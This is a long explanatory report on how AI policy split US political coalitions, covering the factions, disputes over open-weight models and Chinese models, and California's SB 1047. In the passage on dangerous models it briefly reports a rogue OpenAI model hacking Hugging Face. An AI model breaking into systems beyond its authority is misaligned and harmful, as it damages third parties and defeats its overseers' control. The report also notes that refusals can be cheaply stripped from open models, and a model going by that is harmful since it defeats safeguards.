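# How AI policy split and realigned political coalitions in Washington and abroad

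## The political camps before AI, and the policies they came to fight over

Artificial intelligence became a major subject of American politics after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The disputes since then have been more within the parties than between them. Republicans argue among themselves about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI companies, and Democrats about whether to halt data center construction. Members of both parties disagree about selling advanced chips to China. On each question, some politicians have sided with people they oppose on almost everything else.

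On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Donald Trump's first White House who now hosts a podcast, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organized the event, which drew several hundred people (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about it. Bannon then told the audience that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk," and added that AI executives wanted the public to carry the risk while they kept the gains. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum 2026) also reported that Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon thought legislation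 would take too long and wanted an order from the president.

They were further apart on China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology altogether. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "No chips, no black marketed chips." The two men named the same danger and the same culprits but proposed incompatible remedies. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been joking since the spring about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition," according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Whether such a coalition could produce a law depends on what its members wanted before AI came along.

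### The older camps

The free-market camp, which runs from libertarian institutes to business-minded Republicans, wanted low taxes and light regulation and trusted competition to discipline companies. It voted with Republicans except on government surveillance, which libertarians had long worked with progressives to oppose. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hoped to revive that alliance for AI.

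The populist right shared a party with the free-market camp but distrusted much of what that camp stood for. These nationalists and social conservatives wanted less immigration, protection from foreign competition, and a defense of family and religious life. They also suspected large technology companies of silencing them. NonZero Newsletter traces the later quarrel over AI to this older tension between conservatives who welcome markets and those who are suspicious of rapid change.

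Progressives, the left wing of the Democratic Party, wanted to break up concentrated corporate power, reduce inequality and protect civil rights. Unions mostly endorsed the same candidates, but their interests were narrower and sometimes conflicted with progressive causes. Construction unions backed the Keystone XL oil pipeline because it would create jobs for their members, while environmental groups fought it.

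National-security hawks sat in both parties and judged technology policy first by its effect on rivalry with China. In 2022 they helped pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidized domestic chip factories. It drew votes from both parties, though Sanders voted against it. The hawks are the hardest camp to define, because almost everyone in Washington says that the United States must beat China. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen declines to count them as a group at all, because people use that slogan to defend both strict chip controls and generous chip sales.

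Large technology companies had divided both parties before the fights over AI. Over two days in June 2021, the House Judiciary Committee approved six competition bills, most of them aimed at companies such as Amazon and Google. The most far-reaching, by the progressive Democrat Pramila Jayapal, would have let the government sue to break up such companies. Four Democrats voted against it, including three from California, where several of the companies have their headquarters. Two Republicans, Ken Buck and Matt Gaetz, voted for it, according to Competition Policy International's *US lawmakers advance break up antitrust bill*.

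Members' motives differed as much as their votes. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *6 big tech bills clear 1st check* reported that Democrats objected to economic concentration and Republicans to what they saw as the stifling of conservative speech. Jim Jordan, a leading Republican on the committee, opposed the whole package because he feared it would push the companies into working with the government. Both left and right were therefore already hostile to "Big Tech", but that hostility did not reliably predict how a member would vote.

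### The newcomers

Three more groups entered the debate with ideas developed specifically about AI. Justen, who works for a journalism center funded by a large AI safety donor, gives the fullest account of where they came from.

The AI safety camp's first priority is reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It grew partly out of a 1990s internet mailing list whose members wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman machines. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think that such machines would kill everyone, and the community around his writing spread the worry. The camp also grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. The movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made AI risk an official priority in 2016 and has since spent more than $530 million on it. The camp's members come from both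 parties and disagree bitterly about Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Some consider it the cautious developer the world needs, while others consider it hypocritical.

Researchers in the AI ethics camp focus on harms that people already suffer. The camp formed in the mid-2010s around findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in software that courts used for sentencing. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, is among its best-known figures. The camp is on the political left, and the Biden administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights drew on its work. Its relations with the AI safety camp have been poor. In 2023, when newspapers were widely covering the possibility of human extinction, ethics researchers asked why speculation was getting more attention than discrimination.

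The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast and lightly regulated. It grew partly out of "effective accelerationism," an online movement from late 2022 that treated faster technological progress as a moral duty. During the 2024 campaign, figures such as the investor David Sacks backed Trump, and Sacks later ran AI policy from the White House. The group agrees with the free-market camp about regulation, but it also wants a national effort to build data centers and power plants. It tends to equate the success of the biggest American AI companies with the country's success.

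### Two maps of the same ground

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides Republicans and their allies into three camps. "Skeptics," often religious or populist, fear for workers, children and local communities; Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is a leading example. "Techno-optimists" are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to the administration. The great majority of elected Republicans fall between the two. They are pro-business by habit, hold no strong views on AI and usually side with the optimists, though voters could sway them.

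Kate Gage, director of the Higher Ground Institute, counts six factions in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the whole field that she revised just after the November 2026 elections. They are the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, "MAGA Populists," "Pragmatists" who work on the wording of bills, and "AI Populists." AI Populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. An earlier edition of the guide describes them as the part of the progressive movement that wants to hold companies accountable, now entering AI politics.

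| Camp | Three-camp map | Six-faction map |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Techno-optimists | Tech Right |
| Populist right | Skeptics | MAGA Populists |
| Free-market camp | Mostly the large middle camp | No faction of its own |
| National-security hawks | Cut across the camps | No faction of its own |
| Progressives | Not covered | Mostly AI Populists |
| AI safety camp | Not covered | AI Safety |
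| AI ethics camp | Not covered | AI Ethics |
| Unions | Not covered | Divided; some teachers' unions fund AI Populist groups |

The largest difference concerns the Republican middle, which decides votes in Congress but has little money or doctrine of its own on AI. A map of the right therefore has to include it, while a guide to organized factions can leave it out.

These labels are the writers' own, and the writers do not always agree on who belongs in which camp. The American Conservative describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a socially conservative group and quotes one of its advisers among the skeptics, while Gage lists the group as an ally of the tech right. The first map places Senator Ted Cruz of Texas in the persuadable middle, but Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* puts him with Elon Musk and the technology investors.

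People also change their positions on AI. Yudkowsky once wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. Musk, whom Transformer placed among the enthusiasts, quickly endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026 to slow the most advanced AI work. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, courted data centers, then moved to restrict some of them.

The camps disagree more than their shared vocabulary suggests, and people who all call for "safety" may not agree on any specific provision. Gage notes that the word can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children from chatbots, depending on the speaker, while on the tech right it suggests large companies using regulation to keep out small ones.

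### What the fights are about

Most of the disputes concern AI chips, the data centers that house them, and the models they are used to train. AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Developers train models by linking thousands of these chips in data centers, large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Training sets the billions of internal numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds. Because few companies can supply the best chips, a government can influence who builds advanced AI by deciding who may buy them. It does this through export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a license for them.

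A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with open weights. This spreads the technology beyond a few firms, but the developer cannot take the model back or stop users from removing its safeguards. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different systems from one year to the next. A law that applies only to frontier models does not cover most AI companies.

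Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can replace the state rules with a national standard, or it can forbid states to enforce their rules and put nothing in their place, and much of the argument depends on which of the two is proposed. The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* reports that many federal lawmakers favor preemption while many state lawmakers of the same party want to keep their powers. The term "moratorium," meaning a temporary ban, causes confusion because the tech right has sought one on state AI laws and progressives have sought one on new data centers.

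### How a measure becomes law

A member of Congress introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and it goes to a committee. Committee members amend the text in a session called a markup and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A simple majority passes it in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority needs votes from the other party. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president signs or vetoes it.

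The competition bills of 2021 show how legislation can fail after a committee approves it. The Senate was split evenly, so Democrats needed ten Republican votes. Platformer's *The Big Tech antitrust bills get their hearing* doubted at the time that they would get them for any bill except perhaps the one giving antitrust enforcers more money. The four bills that would have restricted the platforms never reached a vote of the full House. Congress did enact the funding measure, along with another that helps states bring antitrust suits, as part of the year-end spending bill in December 2022.

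Supporters of a measure usually get around the Senate's threshold by attaching it to a larger bill. Their favorite is the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A senator who would vote against a chip rule or a preemption clause on its own will hesitate to vote against the whole defense bill because of it. But opponents also have an opening, because the leaders who negotiate the final text will drop an addition that endangers the rest. Supporters can also use a budget procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to provisions on taxes and spending. The executive action that Bannon prefers avoids Congress and is quicker, but the next president can cancel it.

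### Parallel opposition and governing coalitions

Blocking a measure takes less agreement than passing one. Groups in parallel opposition resist the same measure for different reasons and have no agreed alternative, while a governing coalition agrees on a measure and votes for it together. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the groups have endorsed the same text, whether their members in office have voted for it, and whether they want more than to stop an opponent.

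Jayapal's 2021 bill meets all these conditions on a small scale. Buck and Gaetz voted with most of the committee's Democrats for a specific text that would have given the government a new power, though their coalition was far too small. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws had much broader support, but it did not commit anyone to any rule for AI.

Sanders and Bannon have a possible shared text. The Future of Life Institute published 33 principles in March 2026, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies should be accountable, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). The principles are broad enough to be compatible with either a treaty with Beijing or an embargo against it.

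A better test is the bill to halt new data centers that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026, because Bannon has publicly backed it. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the Senate version had no co-sponsors and the House version had 14, all Democrats. Bannon has an audience but no vote in Congress, and no Republican member had followed him by co-sponsoring the bill. It would stop construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation," as quoted in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, which leaves its supporters to settle later what that legislation should contain.

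## Open-weight models: who wanted them free and who wanted them restricted

A company that keeps a model's weights private handles every request. It can refuse some requests, close the account of someone planning a fraud, correct a fault overnight or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this, because users run the model on machines the developer cannot monitor. They can also train it further to remove its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of removing refusals from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. If the developer later publishes a safer version, the old copies still work.

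People on both sides of the dispute accept this account and draw opposite conclusions from it. A startup that has downloaded a model need not worry that its supplier will raise the price, cut off access or change how the model answers political questions. A fraudster who has downloaded it is just as safe from the supplier. Those who mainly fear that a few companies will control AI therefore see publication as protection, while those who mainly fear misuse see the loss of the best means of preventing it. Both fears are common in both parties. (Politicians often call these models "open source," though the license may restrict what users can do with them.)

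### A leaked model and the case for a license

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican of the populist right, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the model had leaked (Hawley, 2023). Blumenthal chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

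The senators first accepted that outside researchers could find and fix weaknesses in an open model, and that openness could keep a few corporations from dominating the field. But they thought that, at this stage, companies could control centralized models better. They said ChatGPT had refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA had written it. Their other examples included spam, pornographic fakes and malware, but not human extinction.

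Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta what risks it had assessed and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. They did not propose a ban, but experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI because Congress was making AI regulation a priority at the time.

Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the same subcommittee that he supported a new agency for AI and suggested that it license models above some level of capability. Hawley and Blumenthal took up the idea in a framework they published in September 2023. Companies building models as sophisticated as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would need a license from an independent body, and license holders would have to test their models and report harmful incidents. A developer that publishes its model's weights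 can do the testing, but it will never hear about most incidents and can do little about the others.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the investor Marc Andreessen argued that large companies were using fear of AI to obtain rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, and a capability threshold for licensing would have exempted most of them. The exemption would not have covered open models above the threshold, and Congress never settled what should happen to those models because it passed no licensing law.

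### Why Lina Khan and JD Vance agreed

The defenders of openness had little else in common. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the startups it funds to be able to build on models that no rival could take away. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and that years of depending on Apple's rules for phone apps had taught him the value of a platform no competitor controls.

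Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and was the country's best-known antitrust progressive, came to the same position from the left. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it, and those companies can set the terms for everyone who builds on their products. When a model's weights are published, any company with servers can offer it. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, describes how competition among companies hosting the same model pushes the price toward the cost of computing. In July 2024 Khan told an audience of startup founders that open weights could free them from dependence on closed developers and cloud companies.

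Her own agency had identified the weak point in this argument a year before. In June 2023, FTC staff warned that a company might release its technology openly to attract users and then close it once those users depended on it. A developer can keep its next model closed, and customers who want to stay up to date then have to accept its terms.

JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, had praised Khan's work at the FTC. He also feared concentration, but because he thought a handful of liberal companies would build their politics into systems that everyone used. In March 2024 he named open source as the solution, which put him at odds with Hawley, his closest counterpart on the populist right. Both men distrusted Meta, but Vance wanted to weaken the large companies by spreading the technology, while Hawley wanted to hold them responsible for what they released.

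Academic researchers also had a practical interest in open models, because they need a model's weights to study its internals. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure "marginal risk," meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already cause with a search engine or a closed model. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it.

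This was parallel opposition. The investors wanted fewer rules for AI companies in general, and Khan wanted more enforcement against the largest of them.

### The case for limits

Some in the AI safety camp answered that marginal risk measures only today's models. They accepted that a model that cannot help anyone make a weapon is safe to publish, but said that evidence about it reveals little about the next one and that a mistaken release cannot be undone. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, argued in 2023 that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open, at least at first. They suggested giving outside researchers controlled access instead, to preserve some of the scientific benefit. The camp was divided, partly because many safety researchers experiment on open models.

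Supporters of openness often compared models to open-source software, which many people consider more secure because anyone can inspect it. The comparison is only partly sound. Openness helps people find a model's weaknesses, but it does not get the fixes to the copies being used for harm. People running a web server install fixes to protect themselves, whereas a fraudster has no reason to update a model that helps him defraud others.

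The better reply, which Zuckerberg made in 2024, was that China would steal the weights of closed American models anyway, so closing them would mostly handicap startups, universities and small businesses. This argument is strongest when the threat is a foreign intelligence service. It is weaker when the threat is an ordinary criminal, who can download an open model but can't break into OpenAI to steal a closed one.

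Some national-security hawks also wanted limits, because published American models were available to China. In May 2024, members of both parties on the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill to make it easier for the Commerce Department to control exports of AI models, including open ones. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model. The closed-model companies had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, and OpenAI cited both in March 2023 when it declined to explain how it had built GPT-4.

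### The Commerce Department's answer

In October 2023 Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on communications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024, and both sides could find support in it.

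NTIA considered restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, or simply promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time." It said officials should instead collect evidence, evaluate it against set criteria and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access.

Supporters of openness welcomed the result. The Open Technology Institute (2024), in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance*, approved of the attention to competition, research and American geopolitical interests. NTIA (2024) presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available. But the decision not to restrict them was provisional and depended heavily on monitoring, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks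 or respond to them effectively. NTIA thus postponed the dispute until open models became more capable, and called for new institutions to settle it.

### DeepSeek reverses the argument about China

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and let anyone use them commercially. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering and came close to OpenAI's best public model on math and programming tests. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

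Before DeepSeek released R1, the hawks had worried mostly that China would take American open models, but now they also had to worry that Americans, and everyone else, would build on Chinese ones. The case for limits had assumed that Washington could decide what the world could download. R1 made that hard to maintain, because developers abroad could use DeepSeek if American companies stopped publishing their models. Altman said within days that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. That August the company published the weights of two language models, its first since 2019.

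The Trump administration adopted the new argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan described open models as geostrategically valuable because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide. It left developers to decide whether to release their models and directed agencies to create a supportive environment for open ones. It also called for evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Khan and Vance had made the argument about corporate power, but it was now about national power and appealed to people who had no quarrel with large technology companies.

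Some hawks wanted to restrict Chinese AI rather than compete with it. Nine days after R1 appeared, Hawley introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China. Its ban on importing Chinese AI technology seemed broad enough to cover downloading DeepSeek's weights. In February 2025 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed the narrower step of banning DeepSeek's app from government devices.

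### Compete with Chinese models or keep them out?

By 2026 most of the strongest open models were Chinese, and American companies were using them. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Two House committees spent seven months investigating the practice. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared it to the spread of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Small carriers had bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it.

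One weakness of the comparison is that a company can run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending any data to China, and Beijing cannot switch the model off. The House Homeland Security Committee replied that a model retains what it learned in training, including behavior that ordinary tests may miss, and that developers can rename a model and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from. The committee also noted that some new Chinese licenses require large users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In 2023, FTC staff had warned that American companies might use the same tactic of releasing models openly and restricting them later.

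The chairmen cautioned American firms against Chinese models, but they agreed with the competitors that companies chose these models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and because the United States had no open alternative at the same price and performance. The report's first group of recommendations concerns building one. The others cover finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying and setting rules with allies. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the inquiry was partly about whether Americans had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to back low-cost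 American models.

When Meta released a small open model in August 2026, Zuckerberg complained that American developers face tighter limits on training data than foreign ones, but said that restricting foreign open models would not be an effective solution (Scott, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse Glimmer Model*).

Hawks and closed-model companies found more common ground on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers had extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. A bill against such extraction got through committee in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). But distillation is also an ordinary way to make small models, and American open developers use it, so they have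 reason to fear a broadly worded law even when it targets China. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that as of mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. Washington was relying on technical defenses, limits on government purchasing and support for American rivals.

### Did dangerous models change minds?

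NTIA had said it would reconsider its advice if the risks grew, and in 2026 that condition was much closer to being met. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model performed at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Within weeks an attacker breached several large South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

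These events led people to discuss a ban seriously. Hedlin, who called a ban a mistake, reported that some AI safety experts expected one "before too long." In November, Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban would look like and whether a government could carry it out. An American ban would bind American developers most directly, and it would not remove Zhipu's model from the machines that already hold it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

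Supporters of openness saw the same capabilities as a reason to keep open models available. In July a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes open models. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open model in its defense because the closed companies restrict the use of their models for cybersecurity. That month 32 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks," including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', according to *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. OpenAI's signature shows that the closed-model companies had moved far toward openness since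 2023, or at least that they did not want to be seen opposing it.

Some conservatives doubted that the change was sincere. In the Townhall article *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, Bolt (2026) accused the largest companies of seeking federal rules that would limit open-source competitors. LeCun and Andreessen had made the same argument three years earlier.

Federal policy continued to favor publication. In August 2026 the administration reportedly told developers that its voluntary safety testing would not cover open models, as Scott noted. The omission is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a developer can fix a closed model after release but cannot recall an open one. It makes more sense if the main aim is to help American developers catch up with Chinese ones.

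On September 1, a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill from Colorado Republican Gabe Evans that still needed the full committee's approval. It would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to the use of American open models and work with companies to promote them, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). A transparency bill from Virginia Democrat Don Beyer would exempt fully open-source models from its disclosure rules, according to *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (LegisLetter, 2026). Neither bill would stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

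Meta changed its practice more than Congress changed the law. It had kept its larger Muse models closed, but in October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treated the release as a partial reversal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model extra safety training and tested it against its own thresholds for severe risks. The license is free for many developers but limits commercial use. Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

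Security may well have influenced that decision, but money may have too, since a company can charge for access to its best model only while it keeps the weights private. Meta was most open when it was behind its competitors and had little to sell. Chinese developers have tightened their licenses as their models have improved. Companies are therefore less dependable allies of openness than researchers or antitrust progressives, whose reasons don't change with their market position.

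Calls for openness continued into December. In September, *We Must Open the Frontier* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) backed demands for more American open models. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

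The Manhattan Institute has suggested a bargain that might attract some people from each side. The leading companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The safety camp would get testing before release, and the hawks would get American models to compete with China's. Antitrust progressives would have the hardest choice, because getting the open models they want would mean letting the dominant companies work together.

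## California's SB 1047 and the state safety laws that followed

Congress never passed the licensing law that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, so the first serious attempt to regulate frontier models came in a state legislature. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, and all of them sell there, so a California law would have worked much like a national one. Under the bill, developers would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe to release, without needing a license, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they had been careless.

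### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Probably no model on the market in August 2024 had passed the 10^26 threshold.

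Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety and security protocol with trade secrets removed. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

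SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, an exception close to the "marginal risk" standard that defenders of open models favored.

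If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of its competitors. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo yearly outside audits. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model.

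Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed state division to oversee frontier models and replaced criminal penalties for false statements to the state with civil ones. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe, though the attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm had occurred. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024) slightly overstated this change by reporting that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Wiener told KQED he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom.

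### Strange company on both sides

Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which belongs to the AI safety camp; Encode Justice, a youth organization that began by campaigning against biased algorithms; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with corporate power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, supported the bill. So did SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which had just won two California laws against unauthorized digital copies of performers. Actors and other celebrities wrote to Newsom that SB 1047 was meant to protect everyone, not only artists.

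Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August, about six weeks after endorsing Trump for president. He called the decision a "tough call" but said he had favored regulating AI for over 20 years. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other but had common ground on this subject.

The opposition was just as mixed. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken the unusual step of writing their own letters against the bill, while the startup incubator Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign to defeat it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, calling it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed." She denied that her opposition was related to reports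 that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's San Francisco seat.

Eight California Democrats in the House, including the progressive Ro Khanna, also wrote to Newsom with concerns about the bill. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote again after the August amendments to ask the state Assembly to reject it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) complained that the bill addressed speculative misuse and neglected harms people already suffered, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. They cited testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist in the AI ethics camp. Opponents of the bill were thus making both an argument from the left about misplaced priorities and the Chamber's argument about economic growth.

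| Camp or group | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety camp | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Hinton, Bengio | No major group |
| Tech right and investors | Musk | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| AI developers | Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Meta, Google |
| Progressives and unions | SAG-AFTRA, Economic Security California Action | Khanna |
| Other Democratic politicians | Wiener, most Democrats in the legislature | Pelosi, Lofgren, Eshoo, San Francisco Mayor London Breed |
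| Other AI researchers | | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng |
| Business lobby | | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |

In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he adopted many but not all of its suggestions. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It still worried about vague rules for audits and the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. The company did not formally endorse the bill or ask Newsom to sign it.

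### The objections and the replies

Much of the argument was about open models. Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that developers would release fewer of them, and that researchers would then struggle to find problems in the most advanced systems. Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for image recognition research, feared that developers would hold back if they could be held responsible for what others did with their work. Supporters pointed out that the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer still controlled, and that the cost thresholds exempted nearly all startups.

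That answers the objection for small companies but not for a company like Meta. The safety protocol had to cover what people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. If tests showed that a copy without safeguards could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could not have published the weights. The AI safety camp wanted to take that decision away from Meta, which wanted to keep it.

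Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener replied in a July letter that the bill applied to any covered company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Lofgren and Eshoo raised the harder problem that someone could publish an open model in another state and Californians could still download it.

Ng also objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its harmful applications. On this view, a law should punish the fraud or the cyberattack and leave the general-purpose tool alone. This approach is weak against a person planning a mass killing, who will not obey a rule about how to use AI, but the developer can test the model and add safeguards before that person gets it. Anthropic similarly argued that precautions by developers could greatly reduce misuse by others.

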